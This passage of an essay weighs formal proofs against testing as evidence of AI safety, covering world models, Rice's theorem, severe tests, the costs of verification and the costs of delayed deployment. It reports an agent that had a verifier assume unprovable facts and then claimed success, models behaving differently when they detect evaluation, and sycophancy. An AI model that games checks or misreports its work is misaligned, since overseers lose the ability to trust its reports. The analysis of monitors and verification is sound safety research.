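Even with a perfect theory of how the body works, modelling a particular body would require data about it. Dickson considers getting this data one of the hardest parts of modelling. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's activity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated than that one.

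Ammann answers that engineers need complete data only if they want exact predictions. In the insulin example, suppose the glucose meter can be off by 1, so the true starting level is anywhere from 19 to 21. Five units of insulin then bring the level to between 4 and 11, which is still within the hospital's target.

Omohundro uses the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, the sum of its kinetic energy and the energy stored in the spring never changes:

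½mv² + ½kx² = E

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). So if you know an upper limit on the energy, you can work out a limit on how far the weight will ever be from its resting point, without knowing where it started or simulating its path.

These examples work because the initial uncertainty stays small. In a chaotic system it grows quickly, until any valid bound is too wide to be useful. Ammann therefore excludes fields dominated by chaotic dynamics, along with problems that depend on what individual people do. So incomplete data doesn't rule out proofs about pumps and power grids, but it remains a serious problem for proofs about epidemics or persuasion, which are much closer to the dangers that motivated the strong claim.

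### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing tool Hypothesis, would include formal verification in a wider portfolio of safety research. But one of his objections is that large models have far too many parameters for today's verifiers. Ammann mostly agrees, but replies that her approach requires proofs only about the effects of the model's outputs within a world model, not about its parameters.

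His main objection is therefore that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

A world model is easier to make trustworthy if it allows for a wider range of possibilities, but too wide a range can leave no action that is provably safe. Suppose the hospital doubts that every patient's glucose falls by at least 2 per unit, and widens the range to between 1 and 3. The patient who responds least now needs at least 8 units to get from 20 down to 12, but the glucose of the patient who responds most would fall below 4 with more than about 5.3 units, so no single dose is provably safe for both. In this example, a safe dose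 exists only if the strongest response is at most twice the weakest. Smaller doses with a reading after each would help, because the hospital would learn more about the patient from each reading, but the proof would then have to cover the whole course of treatment.

This seems to be the crux of the disagreement between Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on her post, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. That goes too far, since the bound on the car's speed is sound and useful if the engineers know the grip of the road. But nobody has produced anything comparable for the systems that worry him most.

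Moving a problem can also make it easier. Measuring how patients respond to insulin is ordinary medical research, and the results, like the measurements of the car's brakes, still apply when the AI model changes. Threat modelling may be how the hospital realises that patients with kidney disease clear insulin slowly and need a wider range, but it doesn't replace the measurements. The two methods fit together better than Hatfield-Dodds suggests. He also argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if engineers had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one needs monitoring to check that its conditions hold.

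AI could reduce the work of building models. Dickson expects it to help much less with models and specifications than with proofs, and fears that an AI able to do those first two well would arrive too late to protect anyone from powerful AI. Ammann expects narrower AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples, while people review the result. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro predict that AI will soon write verified control software in an afternoon, but acknowledge that current tools need an accurate specification of what the software should do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still treats it as a research question which systems and behaviours people can model formally.

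### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that proofs of alignment are mathematically impossible. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. Even with a perfect rule for judging outputs, no algorithm could decide for every AI system whether its outputs would always satisfy the rule.

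The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. Someone with a perfect safety checker could find out whether any program Q halts by writing a new program that runs Q in isolation and then does something forbidden. The new program is unsafe if and only if Q halts, so the checker would decide whether Q halts, which Turing showed no algorithm can do for every program.

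Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) concluded that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that engineers only have to judge the program they built, not every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs, and CSER replies that engineers could design it not to. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem can't in general settle whether people can decide if a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral.

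Particular programs can still be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It passes tests of up to a million steps, but those tests can't settle the question either.

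If a program breaks a rule such as "never do this", anybody can confirm the violation by running the program until it happens, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. For a rule that a program must keep a secret or must eventually answer, no general method can confirm either compliance or violations. A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but in the worst case the checker has to run the program for almost the whole limit. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that these difficulties come from programs designed to cause them and are not typical.

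A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by not trying to judge every program. Omohundro proposes accepting only solutions that come with a valid proof, which would reject some safe ones but never admit one that breaks the specification. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts and operations that engineers have already proved sound. They also propose a run-time monitor that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. Both of their designs still require someone to define which outputs are acceptable.

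Unlike an arbitrary program, a simple feed-forward network always finishes after a fixed number of operations, and if its input has L bits, there are only 2^L inputs to check. Questions about its behaviour are therefore decidable in principle, but 100 ordinary characters make 800 bits, and nobody could check 2^800 inputs one by one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying such networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method keeps computing time manageable in the worst cases. Verifiers still settle many individual cases, as the neural network competition shows. An AI agent that runs a model in a loop with no fixed limit might never stop, which brings back Turing's halting problem. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the number of steps.

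Rice's theorem rules out a universal certifier that could take any AI system and always deliver a verdict. It leaves open proofs about selected properties or about harm, provided that engineers design the system and its proof together. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds that safety, trust and human-level ability conflict under strict definitions of all three, but notes that looser definitions could avoid the conflict and still be useful in practice.

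### Attackers and the strong claim

Omohundro thinks the critics misunderstand the argument for proofs. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness, including those that tests miss. He doesn't think proofs make safety easy.

This is a strong argument for proofs where an attacker can act only through channels that the specification covers, such as messages to a firewall. Elsewhere, the attacker can look for something the world model left out. Omohundro accepts that protection against physical attacks requires a model of the device and of what attackers can do. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that one project, to build a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, would never be attempted or would fail. The proof would cover only the tools and methods in its world model, and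 a good lock-picker would try others.

Attackers also raise the standard that a probability bound has to meet. Dickson accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, commenting on his critique, replies that advocates ask only for a quantified limit on that rate. This answer is good for an insulin pump but weaker for a DNA machine, as Dickson himself says, because even a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far too high, and an attacker could keep trying.

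In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do, even if nobody can prove that the AI systems themselves are safe. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't regard it as an AI safety programme.

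His complaint seems fair as a criticism of the strong claim. Ammann's position is more modest. She argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, and doesn't promise that it will succeed or solve every problem. The objections don't refute that position. But her position gives little support to a rule that every AI system needs a guarantee before deployment, because even she doesn't expect one for a general chatbot.

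## Is a good record enough, or must we know why a system works?

Part of the dispute over guarantees is about when past success gives people good reason to rely on a system. Advocates of guarantees can argue that nobody should rely on a system in high-stakes work without good reason to believe it will behave acceptably. A record of good behaviour provides such a reason only if future cases resemble past ones. A new and capable system changes the circumstances in which it works, so future cases will differ. On this argument, a record alone doesn't justify relying on the system in such work.

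*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act on a computer's results can't simply assume the results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. The hospital needs a good reason to believe that patients will do better with its insulin assistant than without it, but this may take much less evidence than showing that the assistant never errs. If doctors working alone get 1 dose in 100 badly wrong, about 300 representative cases without such an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant makes them less often.

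Good reason to believe a prediction doesn't settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Proving the algorithm correct wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both groups can already trust the prediction completely.

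### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Most scientific computing is opaque to everyone, because no human could check so many steps. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can still be justified in believing the results.

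Durán and Formanek build on reliabilism, the theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but you can't expect the same after a lucky cup from a bad machine. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

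They give four grounds for calling a simulation reliable, and a history of successes and failures is only one of them. The others are verification and validation, expert judgement, and robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. In one of their examples, researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two models, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations connected by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population catching flu. This agreement is a reason, independent of either model's past success, to trust the predicted timing.

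Computational reliabilists don't rely on a record alone. They also accept that a process that is reliable in one situation will probably be reliable only in similar ones. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) shows how the situation can change without anyone noticing. Suppose an algorithm learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers, and uses their postcode to settle doubtful scans. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep sending people from that postcode for surgery they don't need. The hospital may never notice, since a patient who has an unnecessary operation and stays healthy looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the problem.

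Humphreys raises a different objection, that one grave error can destroy trust in an algorithm even if it is too rare to affect the overall success rate. A face-recognition program with an excellent record might place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) that after such an error, people should re-examine their reasons for trusting the algorithm to find out which was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a drug-monitoring program wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility that nobody who judged the program reliable had considered.

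Durán would keep trusting the algorithm if the error was random. To check, he would run it again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is probably systematic. Otherwise, it may have been bad luck. This test seems too lenient for language models, which can give different answers to the same query. An assistant that recommends a fatal dose once in every 1,000 attempts would almost certainly pass the second run. At 200 recommendations a day, it would recommend a fatal dose about every five days.

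A better reply to Humphreys is that the record never supported so much trust. The hospital's 3,000 clean cases show that bad doses are rarer than 1 in 1,000, which is reassuring for minor errors but not for fatal ones. A reliabilist can therefore set a separate limit on the failure rate for each level of harm, and admit that testing can't show that a system meets the strictest limits.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

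Medicine seems to show that a good record can be enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often know a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain why it stabilises mood.

London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. For years, surgeons preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Another trial gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and researchers stopped it early because more people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development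 never win approval, although somebody had a theory of why each should work. London contrasts this with structural engineering, where engineers understand causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will hold. Where such knowledge is missing, he would rather trust careful trials than explanations, and he thinks insisting on explainable AI could lead to deaths if the explainable system is less accurate.

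He argues against requiring explanations of AI systems, which is different from requiring proofs about them. The hospital can prove that its cap on doses holds without knowing why the model makes its recommendations. But his argument counts against the claim that only theory can justify relying on a system.

Véliz and colleagues object that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. They also worry that staff may trust an algorithm too much, and that one recommending chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth. Even an accurate result doesn't help anyone until doctors interpret it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of a system's output can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

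These objections mostly apply to relying on accuracy tests alone, and London asks for more. He wants trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under the best existing care, followed by regular checks once the system is in use. He would also restrict each system to the tasks for which trials have shown it to be accurate. This rule is reasonable for a program that reads scans, as long as any significant update leads to a new trial. It would be very strict for a general chatbot, because people use chatbots for thousands of tasks that no trial has covered. A language model might also detect that it is in a trial and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

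One of London's examples shows how using a system can change its circumstances. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. But if a hospital used the score to decide who needed intensive care, asthmatic patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive, and the predictions would become wrong. The network would therefore have been dangerous to use despite its accurate record, though it was far less capable than today's AI.

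The premise that using a system changes its circumstances is sound for some systems, depending more on the use than on how advanced the system is. A program that reads dates off forms changes very little around it. An insulin assistant might make nurses less careful, but the hospital could introduce it on one ward and measure what happens there, so that the record includes the change. Gradual introduction protects much less if one early failure could be catastrophic or if the changes appear only once use is widespread.

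The argument therefore shows that a record alone is sometimes not enough, but the missing evidence might come from a trial, an understanding of the mechanism or close monitoring rather than a guarantee. The premise about resemblance applies to guarantees too. A proof about the insulin pump depends on a world model of how patients respond to insulin, and the evidence for that model comes from past patients.

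### Tests that a bad system would fail

Two systems with equally good records can deserve very different amounts of trust if one had an easier test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a fault had there been one. On her account, passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test was severe.

An assistant that gives an unacceptable dose once in 1,000 cases has a 74 percent chance of giving none in 300 random cases, but only a 5 percent chance of giving none in 3,000. Only the longer test is therefore a severe test of the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a test is severe only with respect to a particular claim, and neither test is a severe test of how the assistant handles charts that mix up two patients with the same surname if the sample contains no such charts.

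OpenAI's trial of its flattering version of GPT-4o wasn't a severe test for sycophancy, because users' approval counted in the model's favour. Tests are also less severe when a model is aware that it is being evaluated.

Researchers can use auditing games, in which testers look for deliberately planted flaws, to estimate a test's severity, meaning how likely it is to catch a flaw that exists. If testers find nine out of ten planted flaws, they would probably also find a natural flaw of the same kind. The estimate is less useful for natural flaws unlike the planted ones. Random samples of real use can expose any common failure that the grader recognises, including one that nobody thought to plant.

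Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies Mayo's idea to the whole field. He argues that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture and try hard to refute it, so the 0.1 percent of cases that a model fails are more informative than its score of 99.9 percent. In a pilot study, he assessed ten alignment papers for good practice. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample is small and had only one assessor, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0 to 28 percent, but the result suggests that such checks aren't common.

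Independent checks matter because developers may not look where their own system is weakest. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for research on AI safety, one of which requires independent verification. He wants outsiders to be able to inspect and dispute the evidence for each claim. He accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the overall safety of a general-purpose system, and he doesn't claim that his code could certify a system as safe.

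### Why a proof is also evidence

A valid proof removes the risk of being misled by an unlucky sample, but people still need a reason to believe that the proof is valid and that it applies to the actual system.

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and they find mistakes along the way. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so hardly anyone reads them, and the three concluded that such proofs can't earn the same trust.

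Small proof checkers have made this objection much weaker, because many people can read them and use them on other proofs. The social process is then needed mainly to check the specification. If only two engineers have read a pump's specification, it has had much less scrutiny than a famous theorem.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, that a proof about a program does not establish how the machine running it will behave. A proof can show conclusively what follows from a set of axioms, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show that the machine satisfies the axioms. Dickson's objection about the Mars lander is a recent version of the same point.

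Fetzer's distinction is correct, but it doesn't follow that a proof is as uncertain as a record. A type of processor may have run trillions of instructions for millions of customers before it runs the pump's program, so the assumption that it adds correctly is much better tested than the new program. The assumptions about patients are usually less well supported than those about chips.

The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how a proof can make engineers state their assumptions. The rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the software used to store it. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Durán writes that formal verification would have detected the error. It would have done so only if the engineers had used Ariane 5's range of velocities. But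 a proof that the number always fits would at least have required somebody to state that range, which nobody had to do during the software's years of success on Ariane 4.

It is possible to calculate how much doubt about a proof matters. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who believes that a system's probability of failure is below y but has a doubt x about this. In the worst case, the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most:

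x + y − xy

Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a proof rules out failure. Then y is zero and x is 0.01, so the engineer can claim only that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues use the formula to examine reasoning they have met in practice, in which an expert who is 99 percent confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100,000 treats it as certain to be below 1 in 1,000. The formula doesn't allow this, because the 1 percent doubt alone could make the probability of failure as high as 1 in 100.

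Even a short test helps a lot here, because a system that fails every time would fail it. Suppose the pump's program handles 1,000 representative cases without a failure. The worst remaining possibility is that the proof is wrong and the program fails about once in 1,000 cases, which would give it a 37 percent chance of passing the test. Multiplying the 0.01 chance that the proof is wrong by the 0.37 chance of passing and the 0.001 failure rate gives about 1 in 270,000. Together, the doubtful proof and the short test support a much stronger claim than either does alone.

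### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

Safety engineers also combine the two kinds of evidence by building two separate protection systems, either of which can prevent the accident. Bishop and colleagues describe Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with a software-based protection system and a simpler one built in hardware. The software was originally supposed to fail at most 1 in 10,000 times it had to act. In the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim was possible for the hardware, and the regulators accepted that. Extensive testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure only after the reactor had its licence.

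Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two channels to get the chance that both fail, since both may fail on the same difficult demands. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to avoid this problem when one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. He considers this possible for simple enough programs, though never certain.

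Suppose channel A is complex and fails once in 10,000 demands, and channel B is simple and verified but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Both can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. If these two events are independent, then:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does, so it doesn't depend on the two channels failing on different demands. It also makes the evidence much easier to collect. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure to show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but 30 million to show 1 in 10 million directly.

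The result depends on several assumptions. Channel B must be able to prevent the accident by itself, and a failure of A must not be able to disable B. The demands used to test A must represent those it will meet in use. Perfection must mean that B never fails to do what people need, so a proof that B meets a mistaken specification isn't enough. The figure of 1 in 1,000 also needs support, which is difficult because nobody has a large collection of similar verified programs and a count of how many turned out to be flawed. Finally, the bound covers only failures to act, not false alarms.

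Independence is the hardest assumption to justify, because the doubts about the two channels may have a common source. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers misunderstood the hazard when they designed both channels, in which case B is certainly imperfect and A fails once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, this possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability that both fail. That is a hundred times the original bound. Separate teams and sensors reduce this risk, but an assessor still has to estimate how much remains.

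The method suits AI systems that have a simple and reliable way to stop, such as a factory robot with an emergency cut-off. The AI controller would be channel A, and channel B would be a verified program that cuts the power when someone comes too close. Like any run-time monitor, channel B would help less with an insulin pump or a chatbot.

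## What do guarantees and tests cost?

A factory that guards its robot with both a well-tested controller and a verified cut-off has to pay for the tests and the proof. It also has to do without the robot until that work is done. If the robot would have spared people a dangerous job, they have to keep doing that job in the meantime.

### Proving a program by hand

The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel that a team in Australia finished proving correct in 2009. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that the proof took about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code and puts the cost at about $350 a line. That price, roughly $3 million in all, also covers the 2.2 person-years spent writing the kernel and about nine person-years of work on proof tools.

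The proof exposed 144 defects in the finished code, in addition to the 16 already found through testing and early use. With its tools in place, the team estimated that it could build and prove a similar kernel for $127 a line. That is about twice the price of ordinary software, but far less than the $1,000 a line that an industry rule of thumb gives for conventional engineering to a high security standard.

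*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that proofs seem to grow with the square of the size of the statement being proved. A specification ten times as long would then need about a hundred times as much proof, while ten independent components, each with a specification of the original size, would need only ten times as much. This is a good reason to prove a small monitor instead of a whole system.

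Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature that touched less than 5 percent of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this problem in 1979. They thought somebody might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it would then stay the same, but programs keep changing.

Engineers may also give up speed or features to make a system provable. The seL4 kernel mostly finishes one job before it responds to an interruption, which leaves far fewer sequences of events for the proof to cover. Its verified routine for passing a message takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the team's best unverified version, mainly because nobody has done the work of re-proving every optimisation. Image classifiers with certificates are likewise less accurate on ordinary images.

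### Proofs written by AI

AI has cut these costs very quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many steps automatically, but only 27 percent of the time in Lean. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested models on about 1,000 competition problems in the programming language Rust. The best model wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of them, but when given both the code and the specification, it proved that the code met the specification for only 13.8 percent.

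By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported proofs for every problem. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. A second run, in which a cheaper model tried each theorem first, cost about a third as much. The rise from 14 to 100 percent isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the earlier models had one attempt, while the newer one used a different proof language and could submit each proof up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the tool, but a fixed program checked every proof.

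Whole software projects are harder than competition problems. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes to write each of 43 multi-part programs and prove it correct. The best agent met 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the programs, because the parts of a large proof depend on each other. These agents ran on older models than the one that solved *VeriContest*.

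*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with seL4. The two MIT researchers had AI agents verify the 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The project took 102 days, which is under seven person-months even if both researchers worked on it full time. It cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. That excludes the salaries of two experts, who designed the main abstractions and typed 160,000 words of instructions. The two proofs also cover different things. For example, the seL4 team proved that programs can't read each other's secrets, and the xv6 proof doesn't include that.

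The drop in maintenance effort may matter more. Every change to xv6 alters the compiled program and breaks many proofs. In the 25 updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time, and the longest took 12 hours. When repairs are this quick, the objection that programs keep changing is much weaker.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar savings from secunet, a German security company. Agents wrote and verified three pieces of security software for about 150 euros and 16 hours of a supervisor's time. One of them took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates the overall saving at 20 to 40 times but calls the comparison illustrative. For most of this software, the proofs show that it won't crash or read outside its memory, not that it computes the right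 answer.

AI agents can also make programs slower in order to prove them correct. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The specifications didn't include speed requirements, so the slower programs still met them.

All these prices are for ordinary software. Verifying a monitor, a cut-off or a gatekeeper has therefore become much cheaper, but this doesn't help anyone prove that a large neural network gives good advice.

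### Checking the specification

A proof that the nurse's screen never shows more than 25 units of insulin might now cost a dollar or two. Choosing that limit still takes people who know the patients. If four specialists each spend an eight-hour day on it at $100 an hour, the specification costs $3,200, over a thousand times as much as the proof.

When AI writes the specification, the work shifts to checking it. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that writes formal models of existing software and searches them for bugs, at a median cost of $57 a program. But an AI-written specification may be wrong or nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one standard set of tasks, but 94.7 percent of those accepted contained no statement of what their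 result should be. The verifier had confirmed other properties, such as that the programs would finish. The method was never meant to prove results correct, so the mistake is to read "verified" as "correct". In a second system, which tied every proof to a separate specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

The best evidence about realistic work comes from *SWE-Proof* (2026), in which Ma, Mikek and colleagues wrote and checked specifications for 500 real software problems. About a quarter of the AI-written repairs that passed every hidden test were still flawed, which shows that proofs can catch errors that tests miss. The model solved 85 percent of the problems without a specification and 95 percent with a correct one, but writing its own specifications did not improve its results. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The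 others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

People also write wrong specifications. An automated audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications in a benchmark at least once, though some of those may be false alarms. In *AuXSpec* (2026), human review and attempted proofs together exposed 14 wrong specifications among 300 problems. Only human review caught nine of them, after the checker had already accepted proofs of the wrong statements.

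Philipp describes how this happens. In one case, an agent swapped two fields in the recipe for an encryption key. Every proof went through because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake surfaced only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent program. In another case, a person noticed that the agent had told the verifier to assume some facts it couldn't prove, and had then reported success.

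Reading a specification can be nearly as much work as reading the program. The main theorem about xv6 rests on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus a 21,000-line official description of the processor, which itself contained a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with three reference machines and found 35 mismatches. For instance, the disk in the model handled requests strictly in order, while one of the machines sometimes reordered them. They had to correct the model and redo part of the proof. The work of proving something about a physical system therefore includes testing the model of that system.

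### What tests cost

Running an AI model is usually the cheap part of a test. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks, or just under $2 each. A program scored most of the results.

Experts' time costs more. If a specialist takes a minute to judge each insulin dose and earns $100 an hour, the hospital's 3,000 cases cost $5,000. The 3 million cases needed to support a limit of one bad dose in a million would cost $5 million. Experts are also needed for human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, collected 563 baselines for one set of tasks. These took over 1,500 hours, which would cost over $150,000 at the same rate. For tasks that take an expert a week, each attempt would cost $4,000.

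Trials with patients cost even more. Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind the FDA relies on to approve a drug, was $19 million. Some useful studies are less expensive. Bean and colleagues spent only a few thousand pounds on payments to participants, partly because they had volunteers read about imaginary patients instead of following real ones.

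For self-driving cars, test drivers' wages give a rough minimum for the cost of testing. At 25 miles an hour and $25 an hour, each test mile costs a dollar in wages. Driving the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would cost $275 million, and the 11 billion miles in their more realistic case would cost $11 billion.

Each model update may mean paying for tests again, though the proof of the cap does not need repeating. If the developer updates the assistant every month, repeating the 3,000-case review each time costs the hospital $60,000 a year, and a month-long study of nurses would end just as the next version arrived. Developers repeat the automated tests because they are cheap, so the evidence about real users goes out of date fastest.

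### The cost of waiting

The harm from delaying deployment can far exceed the expense of either proofs or tests. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared three rules for releasing self-driving cars in the United States, which allowed general sale once the cars were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. They varied their assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how fast people would adopt them. In the long run, the 10 percent rule saved more lives than the stricter rules under every combination they tried, in many cases over half a million more. In the short run, it saved more under nearly all of them.

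The early cars save few lives. About 37,000 people a year were then dying on American roads. If cars that were 10 percent safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 370 of those deaths a year. Most of the half-million lives saved must therefore come from later years, when the cars are better and more common. The result holds only if releasing imperfect cars doesn't stop or slow their improvement.

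One fatal crash could do that if it turned the public against the technology, and Kalra and Groves acknowledge that people may forgive machines less readily than they forgive drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to judging them by total deaths alone. A car could save lives overall and still put pedestrians in more danger than before.

To apply the 10 percent rule, a regulator also has to know that the cars are 10 percent safer. Demonstrating even a 20 percent improvement in the death rate would take those 11 billion miles, so the regulator would have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and simulation instead. If the regulator is mistaken and the cars are 10 percent more dangerous, early release would cause more deaths until somebody notices. The study's case against waiting for near-perfect cars is therefore stronger than its case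 for releasing cars whose safety is in doubt.

### A worked decision

Suppose a system is worth 10 a month, in any unit. A guarantee would cost 50 and delay release by 12 months, so its full price is 50 + 12 × 10 = 170. It would cut the chance p of a disaster over the system's lifetime by 90 percent. If the disaster would cost L, the guarantee pays when:

0.9 × p × L > 170

With a loss of 10,000, the guarantee pays if the chance of disaster exceeds about 1.9 percent. With a loss of 1,000,000, it pays above about 0.019 percent. The thresholds shift if the guarantee becomes cheaper, quicker or less complete:

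| Guarantee | Full price | Cut in the chance of disaster | Pays above (loss of 10,000) | Pays above (loss of 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 170 | 90% | 1.9% | 0.019% |
| Proof costs 5 instead of 50 | 125 | 90% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
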